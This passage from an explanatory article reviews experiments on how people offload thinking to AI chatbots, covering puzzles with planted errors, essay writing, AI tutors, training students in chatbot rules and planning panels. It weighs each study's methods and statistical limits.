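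In a later experiment with 450 people, they tried to make participants more careful. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. However, they also did much better without the chatbot:

| Correct answers | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
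|---|---|---|
| One puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles where the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two rows is about 12 points without the incentives and 19 points with them. Participants may therefore have rejected more wrong answers because they were solving more puzzles themselves, not because the chatbot was less likely to mislead them. The comparison is rough, since each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also gave the money and the feedback together, so they can't say which one helped.

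### How much people hand over, and what

Other researchers look for signs of thinking in ordinary chats, since most people don't use AI for puzzles with planted errors. In *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026) asked 97 university students to read two texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education and combine them in an essay. Students could use a ChatGPT-based tool as much as they liked. The researchers then grouped similar students twice, by how much they offloaded to the tool and by what they offloaded.

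The first grouping sorted students by their number of prompts and their results on a test of prior knowledge. The 51 students who knew a lot and sent few prompts (2.4 on average) wrote 80 percent of their sentences themselves. The seven heaviest users sent 25 prompts on average and wrote 2 percent of their sentences themselves.

For the second grouping, they labelled a prompt "active" if the student directed the work, for example by asking the AI to move the last paragraph to the beginning. They labelled it "passive" if the student left the work to the AI, for example by asking for an outline. They also noted whether each prompt concerned a detail or a whole text.

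| Profile | Students | Prompts | Active prompts | Sentences student wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying: asked about words and concepts | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Full offloading: delegated whole-text work | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading: asked for summaries and facts | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading: directed structure and drafting | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
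| No AI | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

Some of these differences don't show up in the number of prompts. Limiting students to five prompts would hardly affect the full offloaders, who sent only about five, but would restrict the strategic offloaders, who did more to direct the AI.

The table doesn't show which students thought hardest, though. The strategic offloaders were more engaged than the full offloaders when measured by active prompts, but less engaged when measured by authorship. The profile names may also mislead, since nearly two-thirds of the "strategic" prompts were passive. Authorship is an imperfect measure too, because the software attributed a sentence to the AI only if more than half of its five-word sequences matched the AI's text. Students who reworded the AI's sentences therefore got credit for them.

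Authorship differed between the profiles, but reported mental load did not, and Poquet and colleagues didn't test what the students had learned. A test alone couldn't have shown whether the way students used the AI affected their learning, because they chose how to use it. Clarifiers might have done better because they were more careful readers. Lodge and Loble cite an analysis of 1,445 AI-assisted writing sessions in which writing improved when people modified the AI's text and got worse when they accepted it passively. The same objection applies there, since good writers may be more likely to edit the AI's text.

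### Richer prompts without better essays

In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long, detailed conversation is a sign of learning. Twenty students used ChatGPT to learn about one topic and Google to learn about another. The topics were the internet and the power grid, and the researchers varied the order and which tool was used for which topic. For each topic, students wrote an essay, studied for up to ten minutes and then wrote another essay with their notes open.

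Students typed about twice as many words per message to ChatGPT as to Google (10.5 against 5.3) and used a more varied vocabulary. They also asked ChatGPT to simplify or elaborate on its answers. But when two teachers graded the final essays on seven qualities, the total scores were almost the same (p = .781). The only significant difference was in accuracy, where ChatGPT users scored 4.08 out of 5 and Google users 3.60 (p = .040), though with seven comparisons this could easily be chance.

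Divekar and colleagues call this a paradox because the richer interaction didn't lead to broadly better learning. They suggest that Google users put their effort into finding and combining sources, while ChatGPT users put theirs into working out what they didn't know and asking for it.

A richer prompt doesn't always require more thought, so there may be no paradox. In one of the researchers' examples, a student asked ChatGPT to turn everything it had said into a single flowing essay. This prompt refers back to earlier messages, which nobody did with Google, but it leaves ChatGPT to combine the information. The Google users visited more than five websites each on average, and their search queries don't show the work of comparing them. The study was also too small to show that the two tools were equally good, and it was a weak test of memory because participants could use their notes.

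### Tutors and rules

In a crossover trial with 194 physics students, Kestin and colleagues (2025) assigned the AI tutor instead of letting students choose it. The students learned more in less time with the tutor than in the active-learning class.

Test scores and study time were the measures that changed. Lodge and Loble object that the trial measured short-term performance, not durable learning. The trial also compared a specially designed tutor with a class, so it doesn't show whether the tutor would have done better than an ordinary chatbot, or which of the tutor's features helped.

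Teachers who can't build a tutor could instead teach students how to use a chatbot. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (*Beyond Access*, 2026) tried this in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. After the first week, they divided 50 students into three groups with similar scores. One group practised without a chatbot, one used a chatbot freely, and one used the same chatbot after training in six rules, such as asking for reasoning before answers and checking what the chatbot said. The students took all the quizzes, and the final exam two weeks after the last quiz, without help.

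The training changed some habits more than others. Guided students put reasoning before answers in all of their practice chat records, compared with 22 percent of the unrestricted group's. But they checked the chatbot critically in only 41 percent of their records, and tested themselves or practised actively in 26 percent.

| Average score (of 100) | No chatbot | Unrestricted | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
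| Practice 4, chatbot allowed in two groups | 51.5 | 66.0 | 51.8 |
| Quiz 2, unaided | 65.5 | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| Quiz 3, unaided | 53.4 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| Quiz 4, unaided | 50.1 | 56.8 | 73.3 |
| Final exam, unaided | 56.0 | 56.2 | 70.4 |

Students with unrestricted access to AI did best on the last practice assignment, but guided students did best on the quiz that followed. A teacher would reach opposite conclusions about which approach worked better depending on which score they looked at.

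However, the results are very uncertain. On the final exam, guided students scored 14.2 points higher than unrestricted students, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 28.7. They scored 14.4 points higher than students without a chatbot, with an interval from −2.7 to 31.1. The analysis covered only 37 students, because the researchers left out anyone who had missed two or more topics.

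The researchers also changed the groups in the table after first forming them. Amanlou and colleagues moved two students who had ignored the rules from the guided group to the unrestricted group, and moved two who had followed similar rules unprompted the other way. Students who ask for reasoning without being told to are probably stronger, so this may have made guidance look more effective than it was. Suppose all four were in the final analysis, with 12 students per group, and the two who joined the guided group averaged 30 points more than the two who left. Moving them would raise the guided average by 5 points and lower the unrestricted average by 5, accounting for 10 of the 14 points. The researchers settled the new groups before looking at the scores, but that doesn't remove the problem. They describe their findings as associations, and the study is better evidence that training changes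 how students use a chatbot than that it improves their exam scores.

### Planning before the AI writes

The experiment by Kewenig and colleagues was larger and randomised. It tested a "metacognitive scaffold", which prompts people to think about how they are approaching a task. The 297 participants, all US adults, used GPT-5.3 to write two professional briefs, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid work. For the first brief, about half had to fill in panels before the AI wrote anything. In one panel they answered questions about the message, the reader and the aim, and another helped them divide the task into parts. The other participants had an ordinary chat window. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

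| | Panels for first brief | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first brief | 27.8 | 16.4 |
| Load during first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Minutes on second brief | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Load during second brief (1–10) | 4.08 | 3.93 |
| Recalled topic of first brief | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled topic of second brief | 54.4% | 38.0% |

The panels raised load while people were using them, but not afterward. They also improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. An AI judge graded all the briefs after the researchers had removed headings and other formatting that seemed to influence it. Human raters, who saw a sample with the formatting, found a larger advantage. People who had used the panels gave the AI clearer goals and more structured instructions for the second brief.

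These are improvements in assisted performance. People still had AI when they wrote the second brief without the panels, so the test shows that they got better at directing a chatbot, but not whether they could have written a better brief alone.

The only unaided test was a very easy recall test three days later, in which participants had to name the topic of each brief. Only 159 of them returned for it. The group that had used the panels did better, but it had also spent 11 more minutes on the first brief. Extra time can't explain its advantage on the second brief, since both groups spent about equally long on that one. But the scorers accepted either topic for either brief, in case people had confused the order, so someone who remembered only the first topic could apparently get credit for both. The confidence intervals were also very wide, so the true effect could be anything from small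 to large.

### Making people think first

Before chatbots became common, researchers were testing features that make people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as having them decide for themselves before they see it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that these "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI advice.

Overreliance measures decisions people make with AI, as does the rate at which people followed the chatbot when it was wrong in the puzzle experiments. Reducing it doesn't necessarily improve learning, so more recent studies also measure other outcomes. In one that Kewenig and colleagues describe, students who had to generate ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without the model. In another, people who began knowledge work without full access to AI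 showed better critical thinking and remembered more of the material, if they had enough time.

In the *Who Thinks First?* experiment, people who only had to wait for the writing feature reported about as much effort as those who had to state an argument first. An intervention that seems to work by making people think first may therefore work partly by making them spend longer on the task.

Prompts that people can ignore may have no effect. Lodge and Loble report that Darvishi and colleagues (2024) had no success when they simply added prompts for students to plan and monitor their work alongside an AI assistant, and conclude that such prompts need to be compulsory and built into the tool. In one of the successful studies they cite, by Singh and colleagues (2025), prompts to pause and reflect led people to explore topics more widely during AI-based search. This is a change in behavior during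 the task, which doesn't always lead to more learning.

### Why people may turn down the help that works

Participants who used the planning panels wrote better briefs but rated the AI as less helpful, by 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and felt less in control of it. Kewenig and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 comparison of cognitive forcing functions for AI-generated plans, in which the function that reduced overreliance most was not the one people found most helpful. Students' ratings of the automated notes in the note-taking experiment were also misleading.

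People are sometimes right that effort is wasted. Users of the panels complained that they had to specify everything at the start and that simple corrections were hard to make later. A designer could fix those problems without removing the planning.

But if an engaging tool is optional, it will tend to attract people who already like to think things through. Others don't seem to gain a lasting taste for the work from using it once. For the second brief, 56 of the 153 people who had just used the panels pasted in much of the task's wording as their prompt, even though the writers of the best briefs would each earn £20.
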